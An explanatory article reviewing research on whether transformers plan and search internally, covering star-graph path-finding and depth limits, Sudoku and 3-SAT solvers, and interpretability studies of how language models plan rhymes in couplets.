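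The explanation is teacher forcing, a standard training method in which the model is always given the correct earlier tokens. When it learns to predict the third node of the path 12, 7, 1, 15, it already has 12 and 7, so it only has to find the pair that starts with 7. This shortcut works for every node except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

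Once a model has learned the trick, only predicting the first node can still train it to look ahead, and this works only when every step of the computation is right. Suppose the network could carry out each of four steps in ten ways, one of which is right. That gives 10,000 combinations, only one of which is fully correct. A network with three steps right usually gives the wrong answer, just like a network with none right, so training doesn't reward partial progress.

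Two further experiments support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained models a random neighbour of the start as the first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. They also trained models to write the path in reverse, from goal to start. Even models trained from scratch learned this task, because a model can then find each node with a simple lookup from the node it has just written.

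Later studies have reproduced the failure and found ways around it. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that ordinary next-token models levelled off at about 20% on five-branch graphs, which is chance level. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) also attributes the failure to a shortcut that absorbs the training signal, and presents several changes to training that let the usual language-model architecture solve the task.

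One effective change is to train the model to predict more than one token ahead. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two-branch graphs. With next-token prediction, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. When the network also had to predict the token after next, it reached 100% with 500,000 training examples, although it still wrote one token at a time when tested. In a two-layer version, the extra prediction gave the first layer a separate training signal. That layer learned to attend to the goal, and the second learned to find the node before the goal. Leading language models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use multi-token prediction in training, so results from pure next-token training may not apply to them.

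### Mixed depths and larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues' networks could look more than twelve steps ahead, mainly because of their training data. Randomly generated graphs rarely required looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on graphs that required more. The team therefore built a "balanced" training set in which all lookahead depths were equally common and rules of thumb didn't work. A network trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect at every depth up to 20, the most that fitted in its input. Another network, trained only on depths up to 12, also worked at depths 13 and 14 but no deeper.

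The team repeated the experiment with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", so that finding the next node meant finding the next step of a proof. Training went much the same way. One path-finding mechanism could therefore in principle serve both graphs and simple logic, which is relevant to the idea of a general solver. But the team trained new networks for the sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single network would use the same mechanism for both.

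Their other results are less encouraging. They trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On 31-node graphs, larger networks did not clearly need less training. When networks could write out a depth-first search, three layers were enough, but the task still became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned the written search from fewer examples, though they used more computation in total. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, but they allow that much larger models might behave differently. That caveat is important because the networks they tested were small and trained only on graph problems.

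Ma and Sojoudi prove a more positive result about written search, in an easier setting. They fix the first layer and much of the second, and train only the matrices that control where the second layer's two heads attend. One head produces candidate moves to an unvisited neighbour, and the other produces candidate moves back. All the training examples use the same small graph with its nodes relabelled, and the correct trace visits the dead ends around a central node in turn, returning to the centre after each.

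From this single pattern, the network learns a search rule that works on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with loops. An earlier study, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), dealt with trees, which have no loops and only one path between any two nodes. The new network's error falls towards zero as training continues. In an experiment with 16 nodes, it eventually picked a valid move in all 64,325 situations taken from 300 random graphs. But the two-layer network doesn't look ahead. It relies on the written trace to get out of dead ends.

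### How deep language models get

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps a model can learn to compute when neither the text nor the training data helps it. They used star graphs but asked only for the first node, which removes the Clever Hans shortcut. They trained each model on a single depth, so it could not learn easy cases before harder ones, and left out depth two because the answer there is the node next to the goal. They also shuffled the links, relabelled the nodes at random and kept the test graphs out of the training data.

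Guessing gets half the answers right with two branches but only a tenth with ten, so Xu and colleagues corrected for chance. For a graph with k branches, the skill score is

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. With 70% accuracy, a model has a skill of 0.40 on graphs with two branches and 0.67 on graphs with ten. The team tested graphs with two, three, four, five and ten branches. They counted a depth as within a model's reach if, for at least one number of branches, guessing would match the model's accuracy less than once in 100,000 tries. This standard is lenient for the models tested on only 100 graphs per setting, which needed just 26% accuracy with ten branches.

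| Model | Preparation for the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters, while the open-weight Qwen language models have between 7 and 32 billion. The extra size added at most two steps. It helped much more when graphs had many branches. With ten branches, the small transformer failed even at depth three, where every fine-tuned language model was almost perfect. Graph size doesn't explain the limit on steps either. GPT-4o failed on a 13-node graph with two branches of six nodes but solved a 31-node graph with ten branches of three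 nodes.

The small transformer's success at depth three does not contradict the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. Their experiments included branches with four nodes after the start, and the small transformer also failed at that depth. It still failed with 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or longer vectors.

GPT-5.4 provides the most informative evidence on whether models have a general solver, because Xu and colleagues did not train it on the task. They switched off its hidden reasoning, so it had to answer without intermediate tokens. With instructions alone, its average skill was 0.96 at depth three, 0.86 at depth four and 0.46 at depth five. With three solved examples, it reached 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six. It still beat chance at depth seven but not at depth eight. So a model trained for general use can take an unfamiliar graph and goal from the prompt and compute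 several dependent steps before its first token. One would expect this from a general solver, but a mechanism that only follows links could do it too, and nobody has examined GPT-5.4's internals to find out which it has.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A model can fail at depth six either because it never learned a working method during training or because it learned one but can't carry it through six steps. Xu and colleagues' results point mainly to the first reason.

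Models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never scored above chance. Yet the best models trained on depth five could solve some graphs at each of those depths. The network was evidently capable of computing the extra steps, but training it only on the answers to deeper problems did not teach it to do so.

The course of training is consistent with this. Models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brings accuracy up to chance. Then they either jumped to nearly perfect scores or, in the small transformer's case, began to memorise the training graphs. Results could vary erratically with the number of branches. At depth five, Qwen 3-32B scored 0.99 with four or five branches and about zero with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. Such a pattern could arise if training sometimes fails to find the right method, but a fixed limit on the number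 of steps a network can perform would not produce it.

The models seem to have learned a form of backward chaining. In the small transformer, Xu and colleagues measured the share of the final position's attention to links that went to links on the correct path. If attention were spread evenly, this share would be one in k. It was close to that wherever the transformer failed, and well above it where the transformer succeeded with three or more branches. With four or five branches, attention started at the goal in the early layers and moved back towards the start in later ones. With two branches there was no such pattern, perhaps because a model can follow one branch and choose the other if the first doesn't reach the goal. This evidence is weaker than Brinkmann and colleagues', because Xu and colleagues observed attention without intervening on it.

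At depths beyond those they had trained on, the large models often named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the start, as would also happen if they had worked backward from the goal and stopped early. Such mistakes made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. They were less common in more capable models, which may use several methods at once. These errors also show that the depth to which a model can execute a strategy is limited, even if it is greater than the depth at which the model can discover one.

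As a control, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write the path back from the goal before answering. All the Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even at depth 20, the deepest the team tried. The small transformer did well on most graphs but failed on some with many branches. Tracing the links is therefore easy once a model has learned the method and can write out the steps. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) examines an intermediate option, where models work through graphs using a series of hidden vectors instead of text.

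The team then removed the written steps one at a time during training, so the small transformer had to do more and more of the work internally. With two branches, it reached depth six, twice what it had managed on its own, but with more branches it still failed beyond depth three. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a different training signal on the same task in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*. Their small open models reached at least five times the depth they reached when trained on answers alone.

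These results also explain how Saparov and colleagues reached depth 20 with a six-layer network. Xu and colleagues point out that a deeper graph needs only another round of the same computation, so a model that trains on mixed depths can learn the first round from easy graphs and build on it. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, which may be how GPT-5.4 learned to trace several links without special training. The ceiling of three to five steps applies to models that learn from final answers at a single depth, and is not the most that a transformer can compute in one pass.

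### Tests on newer models

The seven-step result comes from a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 and is a lower bound even for that model, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it, and in the other models fine-tuning did at least as well as examples in the prompt. GPT-4o's result may also be low, since it had only 100 training graphs per setting, compared with 2,000 or 10,000 for the Qwen models. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, because the open models failed just as abruptly with far more.

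*GraphNIAH* (October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, can tell if one node is reachable from another at depths of 4 to 32. The models can reason before they answer, so their scores can't be compared with the seven steps that GPT-5.4 managed without reasoning first. The measured single-pass ceiling for language models therefore dates from spring 2026, and later models may well exceed it.

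## Sudoku and logical satisfiability: constraint solving in transformers

In path-finding, the only rule is that each step must follow a link. In Sudoku, a digit can't repeat in its row, column or box, and a solver often has to combine several of these rules to fill one cell. Researchers can therefore use Sudoku and satisfiability, a related logic problem, to test whether transformers can learn propagation and backtracking. Ordinary programs solve both problems step by step, which gives researchers intermediate results to look for inside a network.

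### Where propagation stops and guessing begins

A small version of Sudoku uses a 4 × 4 grid. Each row, column and 2 × 2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4.

```
    2 3 | 1 .
    . 1 | . .
    ----+----
    1 . | 3 .
    . . | . 1
```

Propagation alone solves this puzzle. The last cell of the top row must be 4, because the row already has a 1, a 2 and a 3. This is a naked single, a cell with only one possible digit left. The bottom-left cell is less obvious, because it could hold a 3 or a 4 without clashing with its row, column or box. But the box needs a 3, and its other two empty cells are in the second column, which already has one, so the 3 must go in the corner. This is a hidden single, a digit with only one possible place left in some row, column or box. Repeating these two rules fills the rest of the grid.

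If we erase the 3 in the top row, both rules fail. Every empty cell now has at least two possible digits, and every missing digit has at least two possible places in each row, column and box. The solver has to guess. Suppose it puts a 4 at the end of the second row, where 2, 3 and 4 are all possible. The cell above must then be 3, which forces a 4 into the second cell of the top row. The cell below must be 2, which forces a 4 into the second cell of the third row. The second column now has two 4s, so the solver backtracks. If it tries a 3 instead, propagation fills the rest of the grid. (A 2 would also work. The puzzle has two solutions without the erased clue, whereas a proper Sudoku has one.)

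Whether a solver has to guess depends on how strong its rules are. A stronger rule could have excluded that 4 immediately, because neither solution has a 4 there. The strongest possible rule keeps a digit in a cell only if some solution has it there, so one step would fill in any Sudoku that has exactly one solution. A network that never guesses could therefore have learned strong propagation rules, or it could be predicting the finished grid.

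### Learning Sudoku from a solver's steps

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained transformers with eight layers and 42 million parameters on 1.8 million Sudoku puzzles. The network takes the given digits as input and outputs the solution one cell at a time, giving each cell's row, column and digit. The team kept only puzzles that a program could solve without guessing by using seven strategies common among human players, so the task requires propagation but no backtracking.

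The results depended almost entirely on the order of the cells in the training solutions:

| Order of the cells | Cells correct | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Order in which the program solved them | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| Same, with beam search of width 5 | 98.03% | 94.21% |

The order in which the digits are written determines how much the network must work out in a single forward pass. If it has to start at the top left, it may need to complete a long chain of deductions before writing the first digit. In the program's order, each new digit follows fairly directly from the digits already in the text. The network must still do some work internally, because five of the seven strategies only rule out digits, and the training text never includes these eliminations. The best score also used beam search, which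 adds some search outside the network by keeping five partial solutions at a time.

Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong cell to fill next. When the program named the next cell, the network filled it correctly 99.02% of the time. The same hints hardly helped the network trained on random orders, which got 54.57% of cells right and had not learned to fill even the easy cells reliably.

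Shah and colleagues also checked whether the network keeps track of the possible digits in each cell. For every empty cell, they compared the digits that the program still allowed with the same number of the network's highest-scoring digits. The two sets overlapped by 93% on average when 35 cells were filled and by 99% when 75 were, although training had rewarded only the correct digit. This evidence is limited because the team read the network's output, didn't intervene on its activations, and used only puzzles that it had solved. Ruling out digits that already appear in the same row, column or box would account for much of the overlap, so the result doesn't show that the network uses the harder strategies.

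The same method worked on zebra puzzles, in which clues about neighbours, house colours and drinks determine who lives where. A network trained on solutions written in the solver's order solved 91.17% of the puzzles completely, or 92.04% with beam search. The clues differ from puzzle to puzzle, so this network gets more of the rules from its input than a Sudoku network does. But the team trained the zebra and Sudoku networks separately, so each is a narrow solver.

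### Rows, columns and boxes inside the network

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) examined the internals of a very similar eight-layer network. They trained it on solver traces for 2.7 million puzzles, and these traces also include guesses and failed branches. The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 test puzzles. They took most of their measurements after the network had read the clues but before it had written a digit, so these measurements describe a single forward pass.

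Probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80% of the time. Probes for whether a row, column or box contains a given digit, such as whether row 2 contains a 7, were perfect in the middle layers. There are 243 such facts, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. This is a sensible way to store a Sudoku, because a solver deciding whether a 7 can go in a cell needs to know whether the cell's row, column or box already has a 7, but not where it is. The storage format changes at layer 4. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed on later layers, while probes trained on any of layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on the other layers in that range.

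In the middle layers, many attention heads concentrate on one row, column or box, or on a group of three. The head lowers the scores for placing a digit in that area if the digit is already there, and raises them if it is missing. When Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated three of these heads, the scores of illegal placements rose by 0.9 to 1.7 in the head's own area and fell slightly in a comparable area elsewhere.

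The last layer selects which cell to fill. It contains 91 neurons (units of the feed-forward operation) that each become active when one particular cell is a naked single, and together they cover all 81 cells. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell about equally. This works because the earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first within the cell in almost 99% of cases. In 1,000 positions with two naked singles, the researchers ablated the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The probability of that move fell by 0.59 on average, while the score of the other naked single rose slightly.

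These ablations show that the heads and neurons cause the effects described. The evidence about the 243 facts is more mixed. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the network's preferred move changed in over 95% of cases at every layer. The directions the probes found therefore influence the output. But the edit also worked in the earliest layers, where the probes indicate a different format. The evidence that the format changes at layer 4 therefore comes only from decoding, as does the evidence that the middle layers contain the full list of possible digits for every cell.

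Together, the results explain one step of propagation well. The network checks all the constraints in parallel, identifies the cells with only one possible digit and fills in one of them. The study does not explain how the network finds hidden singles or chooses a guess, although the training traces contain both. The rules are also fixed in the weights, as in the chess and Sokoban networks, so a head that specialises in the bottom three rows of a Sudoku grid has no obvious use in other constraint problems, such as timetabling.

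### A system built to search that often answers in one pass

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that stores its progress in a table of possible digits instead of text. It is designed to alternate between propagation and guessing. At the start, every digit is possible in every empty cell. The network gives each remaining possibility a probability, and an ordinary program deletes those below about 10%. Deleted digits stay deleted for the rest of the attempt. If some cells are still undecided, the program picks one at random and fills in the digit the network rates most probable. If the network detects a contradiction, the program starts again from the original puzzle.

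Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, found that this system may not behave like the textbook constraint solver it resembles. He directed AI agents that rebuilt it with a stronger search procedure, including proper backtracking and a record of failed grids. They also gave the network information about which cells share a row, column or box. On 180 test puzzles with a 6 × 6 grid and 20 clues, a single pass left exactly one digit in every empty cell, so no search was needed.

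The agents then used 180 harder puzzles with only 14 clues, and the system solved 137. In all 43 failures, and in none of the successes, the first pass had deleted a digit that the solution needed. Komissarov calls this first-pass poisoning. Since deletions are permanent, the search could not solve these puzzles. Six combinations of search method and rule for choosing the next cell all solved the same 76.1%. Backtracking did save effort, since the system completed and rejected 50 wrong grids instead of 74,864.

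Making the program more cautious by lowering the deletion threshold from 10% to 2% also left the same 43 puzzles unsolved, so the network was confident in its mistakes. Relabelling the digits, for instance by swapping every 3 and 7, doesn't change the logic of a Sudoku. When the agents ran each pass under eight random relabellings and kept a digit if any run kept it, the system solved all 180 puzzles without further training. Repeating the pass eight times without relabelling fixed none of the 43 errors. The errors therefore depended on the particular digits, which shouldn't matter to a procedure that applies the rules of Sudoku.

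Relabelling during training had an even larger effect. On 9 × 9 puzzles with 25 clues, it raised the share solved from below 1% to 96.5%. The network still filled 94% to 96% of the empty cells in its first pass, but the share of those digits that were correct rose from about 59% to more than 99.8%. The 9 × 9 puzzles also test generalisation better, because none of their test solutions were equivalent to training solutions. All the 6 × 6 test solutions were, which is unavoidable because so few 6 × 6 grids are essentially different.

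The training target explains why a system built to search can learn not to search. The target is set by the strongest rule described above, which keeps a digit only if some solution still uses it. For a puzzle with one solution, the target is the finished grid from the first step, so a network that fits it perfectly does not need to fill in the grid gradually.

The behaviour changes when the target is less informative. In graph colouring, the solver gives each node one of three colours so that linked nodes differ. Swapping two colours turns any solution into another, so at the start every colour is possible at every node and the exact target deletes none. The first pass decided only 1.4% of the nodes, and backtracking solved 2.9 percentage points more graphs than restarting, averaged over three training runs. The system still solved only about 36% of the sparsest graphs at best and none of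 the denser ones, which an ordinary backtracking program solves in about a millisecond.

Davis and colleagues report very different behaviour on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of puzzles chosen for their long chains of deduction. Most of these puzzles needed search. After full training, the first step solved only 10.9% of them, but with up to 1,000 rounds of search the system solved 99.988% of 422,786 test puzzles. The puzzles average about 25 clues, the same as Komissarov's 9 × 9 set, so the difference probably comes from the length of the deductions rather than the number of clues. With more training, the network also solved more of each puzzle itself and relied less on search. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training steps, the median number of passes per solved puzzle fell from 1,142 to 162.

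The same design can thus predict whole grids on easier puzzles and depend on search for harder ones. In both cases, an ordinary program makes the guesses and restarts while the network supplies the eliminations and preferred digits, so the system isn't an example of backtracking inside a network. A single pass through the network is also unusually deep, because it runs the same four layers 16 times. When Davis and colleagues trained a version that ran them only once, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%, even with search. An ordinary language model would need separate layers for each repetition.

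### Satisfiability and the hardness peak

Satisfiability (SAT) is a constraint problem in which every variable is either true or false. In 3-SAT, each rule, called a clause, lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver must find values that satisfy every clause or show that none exist. Many other problems, including Sudoku, can be translated into this form. One Sudoku variable could stand for "there is a 4 at the end of the second row". No known method solves every 3-SAT problem quickly.

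Most randomly generated problems are nevertheless easy, as Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, explain. The difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. A random set of values satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of its three variables breaks it. With n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions is therefore

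2^n × (7/8)^m.

For 10 variables, this gives about 71 solutions with 20 clauses, 3.3 with 43 and 0.02 with 80. Almost any sensible guess leads to a solution when there are few clauses, and contradictions appear quickly when there are many. In large problems, the chance that a solution exists drops sharply from nearly one to nearly zero at about 4.267 clauses per variable. Solvers' running time has a pronounced peak near this point, because rules of thumb help little there and solvers have to search much longer.

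This peak makes random 3-SAT a useful test. Researchers can vary the difficulty without making the problem much longer, and a model that relies on shortcuts, such as guessing that a long formula has no solution, should do worst near the peak.

### A backtracking solver in written steps

In principle, a transformer can carry out a complete SAT search by writing out its steps. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues proved this in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) for DPLL, the standard method, which combines propagation with guessing and backtracking. They constructed a transformer with seven layers and five attention heads per layer that decides every 3-SAT problem up to a chosen size.

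The construction performs propagation for all clauses in a single pass. It represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each variable being true and one for it being false. A second list has a 1 for every condition that the current values have not ruled out. The dot product of the two lists is the number of conditions in the clause that could still hold. If it is zero, the current values contradict the clause. If it is one and the variable in the remaining condition has no value yet, that condition must hold. In the example above, once A is false and B is true, only "C is true" is left, so C must be true. Attention is well suited to this because it computes dot products with many positions at once.

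The transformer writes each guess, deduction and backtracking step as tokens, so the text records which guesses are still active. The serial part of the work happens through this text, while each forward pass does the parallel part.

The team also built the transformer, using a tool that converts a program into weights. The transformer correctly answered every test problem of 4 to 20 variables. The proof's worst-case limit is p × 2^(p+1) written steps for p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables. On the test problems, the written solution never exceeded 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables.

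Training produced a less general solver than the hand-built one. Pan and colleagues trained language-model architectures with 70 and 160 million parameters on 500,000 written solutions per training set. The models correctly judged whether a solution existed more than 99% of the time on problems of the same size as in training, even when the test problems came from a different random generator. One test set consisted of pairs of problems that differed in a single condition but had opposite answers, so the models could hardly have relied on surface statistics. Between 86% and 99% of their written solutions were valid at every step, depending on the training and test sets. Accuracy fell sharply on problems with more variables than in training.

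The hand-built transformer also has a size limit, because its weights depend on the maximum number of variables. Some failure on larger problems was therefore to be expected. Still, the result shows that a network can learn a procedure that searches correctly in text but works only for problems of familiar size.

### Language models on 3-SAT and Sudoku

Hazra and colleagues tested language models from early 2025 on about 5,000 random formulas with up to 10 variables, presented either as formulas or as menu puzzles in which the dishes ordered and left out have to satisfy every guest. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well in the easy regions, but their accuracy at finding solutions fell to about 10% near the peak. DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of thought, did better near the peak than the other models did on easy problems.

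The drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the weaker models had reached a limit on how much they could search. A problem with 10 variables has only 1,024 possible combinations of values, and those models were more accurate when a larger share of the combinations were solutions. A model that guessed a plausible combination would show the same pattern. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share, which is consistent with systematic search.

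R1's written reasoning supports that reading. It chose variables that appear often, derived forced values, detected contradictions and went back to earlier guesses, whereas GPT-4o worked through a formula greedily and never backtracked. But R1 sometimes made mistakes that a program would not, such as stopping before it had tried every branch, missing a clause, or continuing to use a value after undoing the guess behind it. Its search was also less orderly on menu puzzles than on formulas. Hazra and colleagues conclude that its ability was still tied to familiar formats, although a general solver should treat the menu and formula versions as the same problem.

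Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then. Davis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 on 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in April 2026, and none of the models solved any. In October 2026, they gave 50 puzzles to newer models, which could reason at length before answering. They also tested Snowflake Sudoku, a variant on a grid of joined hexagons whose layout changes with every puzzle:

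| Model | Sudoku-Extreme solved | Average tokens | Snowflake Sudoku solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | 100% | 3,797 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | 100% | 2,303 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | 96% | 2,447 |

The Sudoku-Extreme scores are probably too low, because many failures were calls that reached the token limit or ended in a technical error. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, ran out of tokens on 14 of the 50 puzzles.

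Results are much worse without written reasoning. Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles to write the finished grid immediately. It then solved none of 256 test puzzles. Models trained instead on finished grids with random cells blanked out solved 98.6% of such puzzles with one blank, 55.9% with 16 and 8.7% with 32. The models had to write the digits from top left to bottom right, the order that had also worked badly for Shah and colleagues. The experiment is weak evidence of what a frontier model could do in a single pass, because the model was so small and trained on so few puzzles.

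The Snowflake results are the most relevant here to whether models have a general solver. The prompt numbers the cells and lists the groups that must contain different digits, so the models had to use constraints from the prompt rather than rely on the fixed layout of a Sudoku grid. They made almost no errors. However, Snowflake Sudoku uses the same type of rule as ordinary Sudoku, and the models could write thousands of tokens as they worked. The results show that models can adapt to new sets of constraints when they write out their work, but not how much of the solving a single forward pass could do.

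## Rhyming couplets: planning ahead in ordinary language models

The Sudoku networks learned from puzzles that researchers had prepared. Rhyme lets researchers look for constraint solving in language models without special training for the task. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first line. Couplets are a clean test of planning ahead because the first line sets a constraint that the model has to meet several words later, and the words in between rarely determine the rhyming word.

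A model writing the second line of a couplet could improvise, finding a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could plan, choosing the rhyme first and writing a line that leads to it. A plan made at one position can guide the rest of the line because later positions can attend to it. The natural place to look for a plan is the line break, since it is the last position before the second line begins.

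### Candidate rhymes at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace the computation, they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward operations using 30 million sparse features.

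The sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, although the team had expected to find improvisation. The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line, where they promoted the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons.

Interventions on Claude itself supported this account. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs in structure as well as in its last word. The team could also make the model end the line with "green" by adding features for that word taken from another poem. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word, either "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light",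 for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

It is less clear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features. The examples they present are also their successes, and they estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

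In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different tool, built from two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the line break, the description included a rhyme ending in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break.

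With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, warns that the descriptions can be wrong. The description for this couplet mentioned a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The change in the model's output is therefore better evidence of a plan than the description is.

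### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning by two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning only.

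They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", it has to anticipate the word "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

In the largest model, features for "accountant" promoted "an", mainly through other features that control the choice of article. Ablating the planned-word features made "an" less likely. In examples that a model had got wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the mid-sized models (4 and 8 billion parameters), which therefore have a rudimentary form of the same mechanism. The interventions barely affected sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the default.

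The results varied between tasks. In one, some dogs leave and the model has to write "there is" if one remains or "there are" if more do. Small models calculated the right number but produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so they could find the answer without using it to choose the verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters didn't make this mistake. On a Spanish task that required choosing between "el" and "la", the best model wrote "la" in at most 60% of the cases that needed it, and interventions on planned words had little effect.

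These tasks require looking only one word past the next token. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it began most second lines with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that signal the line is about to end made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. In this account, the rhyme constraint remains available throughout the second line, but the model uses it only near the end.

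Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from the altered and original lines, then had the model complete both while they kept inserting the new rhyme's features. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so the altered wording hadn't made that rhyme more likely.

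The largest model showed some planning over a few words. In certain couplets, features for "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features for a target word while the model was continuing a children's story, it sometimes adapted the preceding words to fit the target. But only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and showed this adaptation.

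A successful rhyme is therefore not evidence of a plan. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The researchers searched for features that both encoded a later word and changed the words leading up to it, and found none. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

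The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort pairs by their second item, which required a comma followed by an expression containing the index 1. Features for "1" were already active when the model was choosing the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. On other tasks, and sometimes at the next token of the same program, the model improvised.

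### Does the wording lead up to the rhyme?

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and averaged each model's activations over 85 lines per family. They then subtracted one family's average from another's to get a steering vector, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it to the activations at a single position.

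Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the original starting four words before the rhyme. This is weak evidence of a plan, because the vector may simply make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in a different word. Steering at the line break is more informative, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

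Maar and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the second line favours the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word, so only the rest of the second line could indicate the original rhyme. In every model, the model's word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the rhyme they were steered toward about as strongly as unsteered lines favoured theirs.

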